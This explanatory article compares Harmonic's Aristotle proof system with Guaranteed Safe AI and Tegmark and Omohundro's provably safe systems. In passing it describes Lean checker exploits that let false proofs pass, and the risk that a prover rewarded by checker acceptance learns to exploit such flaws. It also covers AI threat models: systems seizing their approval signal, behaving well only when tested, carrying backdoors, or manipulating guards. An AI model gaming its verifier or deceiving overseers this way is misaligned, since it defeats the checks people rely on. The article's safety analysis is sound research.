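# Harmonic's formal verification compared with Guaranteed Safe AI

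## Harmonic: what Aristotle proves and what the company claims

Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, the chief executive of the brokerage Robinhood, started the AI company Harmonic in 2023. Its AI system, Aristotle, writes mathematical proofs, and separate software, the proof assistant Lean, checks them. Since October 2026, Aristotle has also checked computer programs and chip designs. This kind of work is called formal verification, which means proving with machine-checkable mathematics that a program, design or system has a stated property.

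Several plans for making powerful AI safe also rely mainly on formal verification. Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of research proposals named after a 2024 paper, would give AI systems mathematical guarantees about their effects on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have called for provably safe systems down to the hardware, and the British research agency ARIA has a related programme, Safeguarded AI. Harmonic already sells a product and promised safety from the start, so it is a good first case for asking how much of "safe AI" a company has delivered when it can prove its AI's output correct. The same question applies to the other three efforts.

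### Finding a proof and checking one

Take a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers. In Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, the program and a claim about it look like this:

```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat := if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_ge (a b : Nat) : a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b
```

The theorem is a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of the property to be proved. Here the property is that, for all natural numbers a and b, the output is at least a and at least b. A proof covers every pair of numbers, while testing would cover only some. If a ≤ b, the program returns b, which is at least a by assumption and at least b trivially. Otherwise a is bigger, the program returns a, and the same reasoning applies.

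Lean treats a theorem as the type of a function, as Achim explained in Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, a 2024 interview. The input types are the assumptions, the output type is the conclusion, and writing a program of that type that compiles proves the theorem. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks the proof. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a 2026 podcast interview, Achim compared proof checking to chess. A theorem is the claim that one position can be reached from another, a proof is the list of moves, and the kernel checks each move against the rule book, which contains only the rules of Lean's underlying logic and three axioms.

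Finding the moves can be very hard, and nobody knows in advance how long the search will take. Checking the finished list takes one lookup per move, and the result is the same whoever wrote the list, so nobody has to trust the prover. It can be a professor or a language model that is wrong nine times out of ten, because a bad step fails the check and the search continues. Achim said that Aristotle's informal reasoning makes "enormous quantities of mistakes", and he considers hallucination useful because it lets the system try things that nobody has written down before.

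Users still have to trust the trusted base, which is everything a guarantee rests on without proof. In the example, that means the kernel, the axioms and the specification. The specification is the easiest to overlook. If the program returned a + b instead, the theorem could still be proved, because the sum of two natural numbers is at least as large as either. To rule out this program, the specification must also require that the output equal a or b. The kernel cannot detect that this requirement is missing, because it has no access to what the programmer meant.

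### Aristotle

The version of Aristotle that Harmonic entered for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for top school-age mathematicians, had three parts. The first searched for Lean proofs step by step, using a language model to propose steps and score how promising they looked. The second reasoned in ordinary mathematical language, broke a problem into lemmas (intermediate claims) and translated them into Lean, which is known as autoformalization. The third was a separate solver for geometry. Aristotle solved five of the six problems, which is gold-medal level, and missed the sixth, as did the systems of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Achim, Harmonic has since consolidated much of this design.

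In its launch statement, Harmonic reported two results for Aristotle on MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. Aristotle scored 63% when it had to write the whole proof in Lean, and 83% when it could hand simple subproblems to outside computer algebra systems and accept their answers. The higher score therefore also relies on trusting those systems to be correct.

The company then tried the method on software. VERINA, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta, pairs small programs with formal specifications. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of 189 such specifications and showed 23 to be false, leaving six open. However, the programs were already written in Lean, which hardly anyone uses for the software they ship.

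### From theorems to C and Verilog

On 27 October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C, the language of much operating-system and device code, and to Verilog, which engineers use to describe digital chips. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, illustrates the process with Heartbleed, a notorious bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. A client could ask a server to send back more data than the client had sent, and the server would make up the difference with data from its own memory, including passwords and keys.

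A deterministic compiler with no AI in it first translates the code into Lean. For C, it handles memory with separation logic, a way of reasoning about which piece of code may touch which piece of memory. If the programmers have written assertions into their code, the compiler turns these into Lean theorems too. If a user types a property in English (for Heartbleed, that the response is never longer than the request), the AI writes the theorem. Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер*, for the Russian security site SecurityLab, that Aristotle can also propose its own properties.

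The AI then searches for a proof one step at a time and backs up whenever Lean rejects a step. Aristotle reports each property as proved, refuted, or unresolved. A proved property comes with a list of the assumptions behind the proof, and a refuted one comes with a counterexample that the user can run on the code. "Unresolved" means that Aristotle could neither prove nor refute the property.

Harmonic concludes that a result "never rests on the AI being right". This is correct for the proof search, as long as the checker works, and it is a strong property. It is only half true for the theorem. If the AI mistranslates an English sentence into Lean, the result is a valid proof of something the user did not ask for, and a user who can't read Lean has no independent way to check the translation. Coverage has the same problem, because a long list of proved properties is only as useful as the properties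 on it, and the AI may have chosen them.

The fixed compiler is also part of the trusted base, because if it models C incorrectly, the theorem is about a slightly different program. The ordinary C compiler and the processor are part of it too, because they determine what the machine does with the verified source code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) narrows this gap between source code and machine by proving security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

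### A number library and a fusion reactor

Harmonic's main example in C is LibTomMath, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. The Dropbear SSH software and the Tcl language both use it. According to Antipov, Aristotle fixed three bugs in the library and made modular exponentiation, the central operation of RSA encryption, 31–38% faster. Harmonic says it proved the faster code against the same specification. Fonseca, a programming-languages researcher, describes this in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* as a proof that the faster version is equivalent to the original.

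A functional proof of this sort covers only the numerical output. Harmonic measured the speed gain in its own tests, and Antipov notes that the company's results have had no independent comparative evaluation. A specification of outputs also doesn't cover how the running time varies with the input, which matters in cryptography because attackers can sometimes work out a key from timing alone.

The fusion case comes from a customer's account of work at DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. Researchers at General Atomics described their work with Aristotle in an abstract for an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026), Aristotle used one research paper and a 254-word prompt to recreate C code that calculates the attachment fraction, a measure of how far hot plasma still reaches the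 plates of the reactor's exhaust. It also wrote a Verilog version for a programmable chip and proved on the first attempt that the two versions agree bit for bit, all in four hours. Separately, Aristotle found several rare errors in Verilog that the facility was already using in a diagnostic system. The researchers thought that finding them by hand could have taken days.

The news coverage made this sound a little grander. *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters story on KSL, describes Aristotle rebuilding "part of its reactor-control software", which is accurate, though the part was one algorithm. In a testimonial for Harmonic, Mitchell Clark of DIII-D says that Aristotle "verified the safety of the C code". Harmonic advertises its C product as a way to prove the absence of undefined behaviour, meaning operations, such as reading past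 the end of an array, whose result the language does not define. Clark probably means safety in that sense.

None of the reported proofs establishes that the paper's formula is right or that a reactor controlled by this code will work as intended. Bit-for-bit equivalence also doesn't show that Aristotle interpreted the paper correctly, because two implementations could share the same misreading and still match. The reported theorems are about C and Verilog, and a theorem about the plasma would need a mathematical description of the plasma.

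### True theorems about the wrong thing

Tenev said on The Cognitive Revolution that a Lean certificate removes the need for human checking, provided there is no bug in the kernel or in how somebody set up the statement. Aristotle's work on one of the many problems Paul Erdős left behind illustrates the second risk.

Erdős problem 124 is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of certain bases. Late in 2025 Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved it without direct human help. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) reports that Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who had put the problem to Aristotle, believed the Lean statement faithfully captured a stronger form of the conjecture given on the problem's web page. The article also quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out an important assumption. Without it, the problem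 follows from Brown's criterion, a theorem that mathematicians already had. Under this criterion, if an increasing list of positive whole numbers begins with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, every positive whole number is a sum of distinct terms from the list. Nobody had noticed this connection until Aristotle found a proof, within hours, of what Tao called the weaker version of the problem.

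Lean worked correctly here. According to Alexeev, the formal statement matched the text, and the proof matched the formal statement. The text, however, did not match the harder problem Erdős had intended. Such a mismatch does little harm in mathematics, and this one arguably did some good by exposing the faulty wording. But it took an expert to judge the theorem's significance, and most software specifications are not reviewed by someone with Terence Tao's expertise.

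VERINA also contained a misstated specification, for a function that picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. The specification handled ties badly, and Harmonic reports that Aristotle refuted it with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 and k = 2, where 4 and 1 each occur twice. The error came to light because the specification was too strict for the program to meet. When a specification is too weak, like the one that a + b satisfies, the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the error.

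One remedy is to take the specification from a source other than the prover. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) did this at the firm Runtime Verification, as described in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. They translated production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and took the mathematical targets from existing specification libraries. Aristotle and a rival AI prover, Aleph, then only had to supply the proofs.

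### Bugs in the checker

Several bugs in the checking software came to light in 2026. In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that exploited one of them. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) explains how it works. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, faster, by running compiled code. When one string-slicing function was asked for a slice at an astronomically large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. A proof that uses both answers can conclude that the empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

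The proof relied on a feature called native_decide, which takes the compiled code's answer as an extra axiom and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. The problem was not a soundness bug in the kernel. Users can see the extra axiom by asking Lean to print the theorem's axioms. Lean's developers finished fixing the problem five days after the report. Harmonic's published refutation of the VERINA specification also uses native_decide. This matters little there, since anyone can run the program on a list of five numbers, but it shows that a proof "checked by Lean" can depend on the compiler as well as the kernel.

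The kernel itself had worse bugs that summer. A kernel is unsound if it can accept a proof of False, because any theorem follows from False. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and the bug did not affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

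Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding one. Lean accepted it because the kernel had failed to check certain parameters of nested data types, and Lean's developers acknowledged that the exploit worked even under comparator. According to their postmortem, which skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. In August they listed fixes for three further soundness bugs, one of which also affected comparator.

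Bugs like these are hard to trigger by accident. The Collatz exploit had to send a declaration straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would normally have caught it. The risk is close to zero for a mathematician who is trying to be right, but it is greater for an AI prover. Achim told Sequoia Capital that Harmonic derives its training signals from the results of Lean's checks. Such training rewards whatever Lean accepts, and a proof of False would let the prover prove every theorem. None of these bug reports involves Aristotle. Still, the slogan that results never rest on the AI being right omits that they rest on the checker being right, and a stronger prover is more likely to find flaws in the checker.

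*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator but is flawed because of a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean. The post predicts that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find the flaw, and describes this as a safety risk.

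### What Harmonic says about safety

Harmonic made its largest claim in its launch statement, where it wrote that models with transparent and automatically checkable reasoning "will be fundamentally safe in ways that the current generation of models are not". It also wrote that for AI systems to be "truthful, explainable, and aligned with us", people must give them powerful and verifiable reasoning. In that sentence, Harmonic describes verifiable reasoning as necessary for alignment but gives no argument that it is sufficient.

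"Safe" in the launch statement seems to mean roughly "reliable". Harmonic complains there that existing models hallucinate, sound just as confident when they are wrong, and fail unpredictably, and it promises uses in aerospace, chip design, industrial systems and healthcare. Read that way, the claim is reasonable, because a working kernel won't accept a false lemma, however confident the model is in it. Harmonic's later claims are narrower and easier to test. *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* promises code generation "that doesn't require human verification", and the 2026 product page promises only results that don't depend on the AI being right.

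Proofs of this kind constrain an output but not the aims of the system or its user. A "refuted" verdict on a memory-safety property comes with an input that makes the code misbehave, which is useful both to the code's owner and to anyone who wants to attack it.

The founders have said little about broader AI risk. Their Sequoia Capital interview doesn't cover loss of control or alignment, although it dwells on recursive self-improvement, which Achim finds exciting in mathematics because "there is no upper bound". On The Cognitive Revolution, the interviewer asked them directly whether they worry about safety. Tenev answered that "right now we're not so worried about it", because Harmonic tightly constrains what the system can output. He expected the first dangers to look like cybersecurity incidents, caused by models that act on their own and call other systems. He thought Harmonic was probably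 not at the danger frontier and could learn from others' mistakes. He also said that humans should be in charge and "calling the shots". When asked about looking inside the model, Achim replied that Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by producing formally verified output. Formal verification is a reason to trust a proof, but it doesn't establish whether the system that wrote the proof can be trusted with other tasks.

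Tenev acknowledged that Harmonic would have to take safety "much more seriously" once it connected the model to the outside world and the output was no longer just Lean files. By October 2026 Aristotle was repairing a C library that SSH software relies on and writing chip code for a fusion laboratory. This work goes beyond Lean files, but people still decide whether to run the code, so Aristotle is far from being an agent with access to somebody's email. The founders don't say in either interview what taking safety more seriously would involve.

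## The 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper, and how Harmonic measures up to it

Harmonic's founders left open what safety would require once an AI acts on the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that nobody should rely on a powerful AI in a safety-critical role without a mathematical guarantee about its effects. It is a position paper that argues for a research direction and reports no experiments. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Co-author Ben Goldhaber said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that several of them had noticed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit how far their separate plans were converging. The paper calls the whole family of plans Guaranteed Safe AI, or GS AI.

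### The danger and the limits of testing

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" summarises three arguments for worrying that AI systems could cause serious harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. First, an AI that solves open-ended problems needs a formal statement of what counts as a solution, and such statements tend to differ from what people meant. Second, greater intelligence is a large advantage in a conflict of interests. Third, an AI may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal. For example, a system trained on human approval could learn to take control of the approval signal. Harmonic's launch statement addressed the milder problem of unreliable output.

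Developers mostly look for dangerous behaviour by testing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests find real faults, but they don't think passing them can give high assurance that a system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

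Even honest test results apply only if deployment resembles the tests. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without intervention looks very reliable, but human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the old figure would then no longer apply. The problem is worse with powerful AI, because its actions are likely to create untested situations.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" takes civil engineering as its model. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory in general more than formal proof in particular, since bridge engineers achieved this without proof assistants. Harmonic draws a similar contrast when it calls truthful and interpretable AI "a formal systems challenge rather than just a statistical one".

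### World model, specification and verifier

A GS AI system needs three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states formally which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Co-author Nora Ammann stressed on The Cognitive Revolution that the world model is best thought of as separate from the AI's internal picture of the world. People can therefore inspect the world model even when they can't interpret the AI.

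The paper's Definition 3.1 sets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's risk criteria, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or a comparable assurance.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of including too many possibilities.

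An appendix gives a more formal version. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for the AI's actions and O for its observations. Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. The four parts then have these types:

```
policy          π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
world model     m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
specification   ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
verifier        V : Π × M → P([0, 1])
```

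Δ means "probability distributions over" and P means "sets of". The policy takes everything the AI has seen and done and returns probabilities for its next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because people sometimes don't know the right probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

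Suppose the score is the worst-case probability of a serious accident in a year. The world model allows two accident probabilities, 0.0002 and 0.0005, and nobody knows which is right. A sound verifier must return an upper bound of at least 0.0005. If society tolerates anything below 0.001, a bound of 0.0005 passes.

The formal version requires less than the three criteria. A system could satisfy it with a plainly false world model, or with a permitted range that only its developer finds acceptable. Criteria 1 and 3 rule these cases out, but they are stated in ordinary language, and no proof assistant can check whether a system meets them.

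### What DIII-D would need

Without a world model, Dalrymple and colleagues point out, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. With one, it becomes possible to verify how outcomes relate to inputs. Harmonic's fusion work at DIII-D shows how much this changes. Compare two claims about a reactor controller:

- For every input that meets the stated conditions, the code runs without undefined behaviour.
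- For every plasma behaviour that the world model allows, the probability that the plasma damages the reactor during a run is at most δ.

The first claim is about C, so Aristotle can attempt a proof using only a model of the language. The second mentions plasma, damage and probability, none of which appears in the semantics of C. To prove it, somebody would have to model how the plasma responds to the magnets and heating, and model the sensors' errors and delays. They would also have to define damage, perhaps as exceeding a temperature limit on the exhaust plates, and choose δ.

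Neither claim implies the other. A plate can melt because flawless code implements a bad formula, and an independent safety system might end the run before a memory error damages the reactor. A guarantee about damage therefore has to cover the whole system, of which the verified code is one component.

Physicists already have some of the models that a GS AI guarantee would need. *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) describes two physics codes optimised to run on the facility's control system. One provides information about plasma stability limits. The other models the microwaves that heat the plasma, and it ran consistently in under 20 milliseconds. *Validation of NSFsim as a Grad-Shafranov equilibrium solver at DIII-D* (Clark, Nurgaliev and colleagues) tests a simulator relevant to controlling the plasma's shape. A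 GS AI guarantee would also require a defensible limit on how wrong such models can be under any conditions the controller might create.

The world model can leave out anything that has no bearing on damage, and it doesn't have to predict what the human operators will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people nondeterministically, which means listing everything an operator might do, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold in every case. They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to bring the system to a safe state. At DIII-D, the backup would itself have to handle a hot plasma safely.

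### When the world model is wrong

The paper includes a simple calculation of what a proof is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound on safety is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With ε at one in a million, it is about 99.9%. The actual failure rate in the first case may be lower than 63% because many errors in the model will be harmless, but the proof gives no assurance after an error has occurred.

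A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds. If it ran continuously with ε at one in a million, the assurance would be about 84% after an hour and about 1% after a day. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely accurate models or frequent re-verification. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests deploying an AI for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

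Someone also has to establish ε. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a model errs less than once in a million steps takes about three million independent steps without an error. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, which is the same weakness that "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" identifies in testing AI systems directly. An AI that optimises hard may also steer towards states where the model is too optimistic, so a value of ε measured under ordinary operation could be much too low.

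Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the worry that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The second is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and GS AI at least requires them to be written down. Both are good replies, although writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. The third is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because a dangerous AI might predict the world well through a network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict where the model has to cover human behaviour.

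### Aristotle on the paper's scales

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. It doesn't rate Aristotle, so the placements here are this reference's own.

| Scale | Aristotle on pure mathematics | Aristotle on C and Verilog | A damage guarantee at DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|
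| World model (0–5) | None needed | About 3, covering only the language | At least 3, covering the plasma |
| Specification (0–7) | A theorem, usually with no safety content | 3, or nearer 2 if nobody checks the AI's translation | At least 3 |
| Verifier (0–10) | 9 | 9 for proved properties | 8 or higher |

Aristotle does best as a verifier. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which can be a proof that the probability is zero relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code. This assumes the checker is correct, and Lean's kernel had bugs in 2026. Properties that Aristotle leaves unresolved get no guarantee.

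Harmonic's specifications rank lower. Level 3 is for hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise, such as memory safety. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. When a Harmonic customer types a request in English and can't read the resulting Lean theorem, the situation is uncomfortably close to level 2, although the theorem is fixed and an expert could inspect it. Nobody has anything like a level 7 specification, which would encode everything people might want in every context.

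At level 0 of the world-model scale, there is no explicit world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A theorem about whole numbers trivially meets the level 5 description, so pure mathematics avoids the hardest part of GS AI. To verify C code, Harmonic needs a model of the language and its memory, but not of physical processes such as those in a plasma. This model is comparable to the expert-audited models of level 3 if experts have audited it.

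### Where Harmonic's work fits

Much of Aristotle's work on code counts as GS AI, judging by the paper's examples. The first example is using a language model to translate code from one language to another. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the original and free of certain kinds of security hole. The world model consists only of conditions on the inputs and a threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do. Aristotle's work at DIII-D, where it proved that its C and Verilog versions agree, has nearly the same form. So does its work on LibTomMath, if the threat model leaves out timing attacks.

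GS AI also doesn't require anyone to trust or understand the AI that produced an output. The guarantee holds if the verifier can show that the output meets the specification relative to the world model. Harmonic relies on the same principle when it accepts proofs from a model that constantly makes mistakes. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a summary of the research agenda, describes two uses for GS AI. One is to get highly trusted outputs from AIs that people don't fully trust, which is Harmonic's business. The other, which Harmonic doesn't offer, is to put a gatekeeper between people and a dangerous AI, as in ARIA's original plan.

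Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that resembles the early Aristotle. Because verification takes a great deal of expert labour, they propose automating it with an agent that only interacts with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts. The agent would learn only mathematics and computer science and could not meaningfully affect the real world, which limits its opportunities to seek power. Tenev gave much the same reason for not yet worrying about safety. Harmonic's goal is also fairly narrow. It wants mathematical superintelligence and, The Decoder reported, is not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But an AI that takes requests in English and repairs widely used C code no longer operates in the restricted setting that made the proposed agent low-risk.

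Autoformalization is the closest technical link. Dalrymple and colleagues list a 2020 proposal by co-author Christian Szegedy among their central examples of GS AI, and it appears in their chart of approaches to verification. In the version they outline, language models translate the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements, and a prover tries to prove them. If the prover succeeds, and the statement is as useful for proving other results as its informal counterpart, the system treats the translation as correct and trains on it. The translator and the prover improve together. This test is sensible but fallible, because a mistranslated theorem can be both provable and useful. Daily Nous' *New AI Venture Focuses on Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) reported that Aristotle could already translate between ordinary language and Lean by July of that year.

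### Risk limits and missing effects

Harmonic is furthest from GS AI on the first criterion. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to limit how many accidents of a given size may happen each year, and developers to show that their systems stay within that limit. With Aristotle, a customer or the AI itself chooses the properties to verify, and nobody sets an acceptable rate of harm. Public deliberation would make little sense for a big-number library, and the paper's own code-translation example doesn't involve any either, so the criterion seems to matter mainly for systems that could hurt many people.

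A narrow proof can meet the third criterion if the specification is narrow enough, because the world model has to cover only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification is that a program never reads past the end of an array, the only relevant effects are memory accesses. The resulting system is "guaranteed safe" only in the sense that the specification captures, and a memory-safety proof leaves out nearly everything people fear from advanced AI.

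Broad specifications have their own problems. Someone who had declined to co-author the GS AI paper criticized it in a reply to Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a post on projects in this area. The commenter supported the research but found the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification" and denied that any of its approaches guarantee safety, because safety depends on the surrounding social and technical system. As an exercise, the commenter asked what a world model and specification for a biology lab would look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research. This objection is more damaging to GS AI than to Harmonic, which promises much less on its product page.

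*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* presents GS AI as one part of a portfolio that includes testing and other safety research, not as a complete solution. It argues that partial successes, such as verified security software, would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail. Aristotle could contribute a good deal to these partial successes.

### Szegedy and the other authors since 2024

Szegedy has worked on both GS AI and commercial formal reasoning. He was at xAI when the GS AI paper appeared, and by September 2025 he was chief scientist at Morph Labs, which, like Harmonic, works on formal reasoning. In TWIML AI Podcast's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), he argues that formal reasoning offers a robust path to AI safety because ordinary language-model reasoning is prone to errors and subversion. He also expects it to produce verified training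 data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields. His position is close to Harmonic's, and the same technique serves both safety and capability. More capable mathematical AI would help build GS AI's verifiers, but it wouldn't by itself supply a world model or determine which risks are acceptable.

Tegmark has also moved towards AI-written verified code, which he calls vericoding. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, he reported success rates of 82% in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

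Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted in 2024 that within two years an AI tool might produce a formally verified implementation "in an afternoon" from a specification of the requirements. Their example was software to control an industrial process. Harmonic announced its four-hour job at DIII-D a little over two years later. The prediction holds up well, but the match is imperfect because Aristotle proved only that two versions of one algorithm agree.

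Nobody who wrote the 2024 paper appears to have published an assessment of whether Harmonic's work counts as GS AI. A newsletter on the field has come closer. Its issue *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covered VERINA, the benchmark on which Harmonic later tested Aristotle. By the end of that year the newsletter, renamed *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, had welcomed a mathematics company's move into program synthesis and asked readers with access to Aristotle to try it on FVAPPS, another benchmark for verified code.

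## Tegmark and Omohundro: proofs down to the hardware

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made a bolder case than the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, which both men co-wrote a year later. It proposed powerful hardware that runs only programs with a machine-checkable proof that they obey human rules. Dangerous machines, such as drones and DNA synthesisers, would also need such a proof before they could act. The paper's subtitle describes this approach as "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as people in every area.

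### Why they think only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary more intelligent than people. It could persuade, bribe or blackmail whoever guards a dangerous facility, and it could fake evidence that a system is safe. But however intelligent it is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that proof is necessary on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds in every state the computer can reach, a proof of it exists. Otherwise, some reachable state violates the property. They conclude that if no safety proof exists, the system must have a flaw, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

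This argument is sound for a finite machine with a complete description, but it concerns only whether a proof exists. Engineers usually know only that nobody has found one, and a system can be safe without anyone having proved it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but answer that people would then have to act on belief or evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This second argument is stronger and doesn't rely on Gödel.

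A flaw can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Every message has a digital signature that would pass the check, and a forger could search for it without the key. Security depends on that search taking too long, which nobody has proved for any signature scheme in common use. The 2023 proposal uses signatures and keys throughout, so even a finished version would depend partly on unproved assumptions.

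Tegmark and Omohundro are also more careful in the text than in the subtitle, writing that theirs may be the only "guaranteed" solution to the control problem. That claim is nearly true by definition if a guarantee has to be a mathematical proof, and it leaves open whether other methods could make AI safe enough.

### Proof-carrying code and provable contracts

The basic building block is proof-carrying code, which George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a formal specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The operating system can record which proofs it has checked, so it needs to check each program's proof only once.

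Provably compliant hardware is hardware that provably meets a formal specification. One example is a graphics chip that can run only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is secure hardware that controls a physical action and checks a formal condition before allowing it. Meta-contracts govern how people may change the contracts, for example by a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro's general term is "provably compliant system", which can include social arrangements as well as machines.

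They want many of these checks. In their bioterrorism scenario, an attacker would need safety proofs to get a pathogen design from a biochemical AI, run the AI on a data centre's chips, synthesise the DNA and fly the drones that spread the virus. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them. All providers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to comply, much as drug companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug.

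Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed AI to be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well. A network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, so training can improve the network step by step. Once the network has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

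They suggest two ways to get that code. An AI could write down what it knows, as a physicist writes down a law of motion, although they worry that this may take an AI already at AGI level. Or another AI could study the trained network and extract the algorithm, which is the most ambitious aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. As a test, they propose training a network on sorted lists and seeing whether researchers can recover the sorting algorithm from it.

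This is the most speculative part of the plan. Sorting has a short algorithm, but much of what a language model has learned may have no compact form that anyone could specify or verify. In a later comment under Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro agreed that verifying the weights of systems like transformers is unlikely to be practical. He emphasized instead that, whatever the network computes, a gatekeeper must check a proof before the network's solution can affect the world.

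### A DNA synthesiser, step by step

Omohundro's comment also describes a synthesiser that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. A full guarantee would need roughly these steps:

1. **Specify the rule.** For every sequence s, the machine makes s only if s is on a list L that carries the board's valid signature:

```
∀ s,  makes s → (s ∈ L ∧ validSignature board L)
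```

2. **Prove the software correct.** The controller's code must follow the rule for every possible order, including malformed orders meant to crash it. If the code is in C, Aristotle could attempt much of this step.
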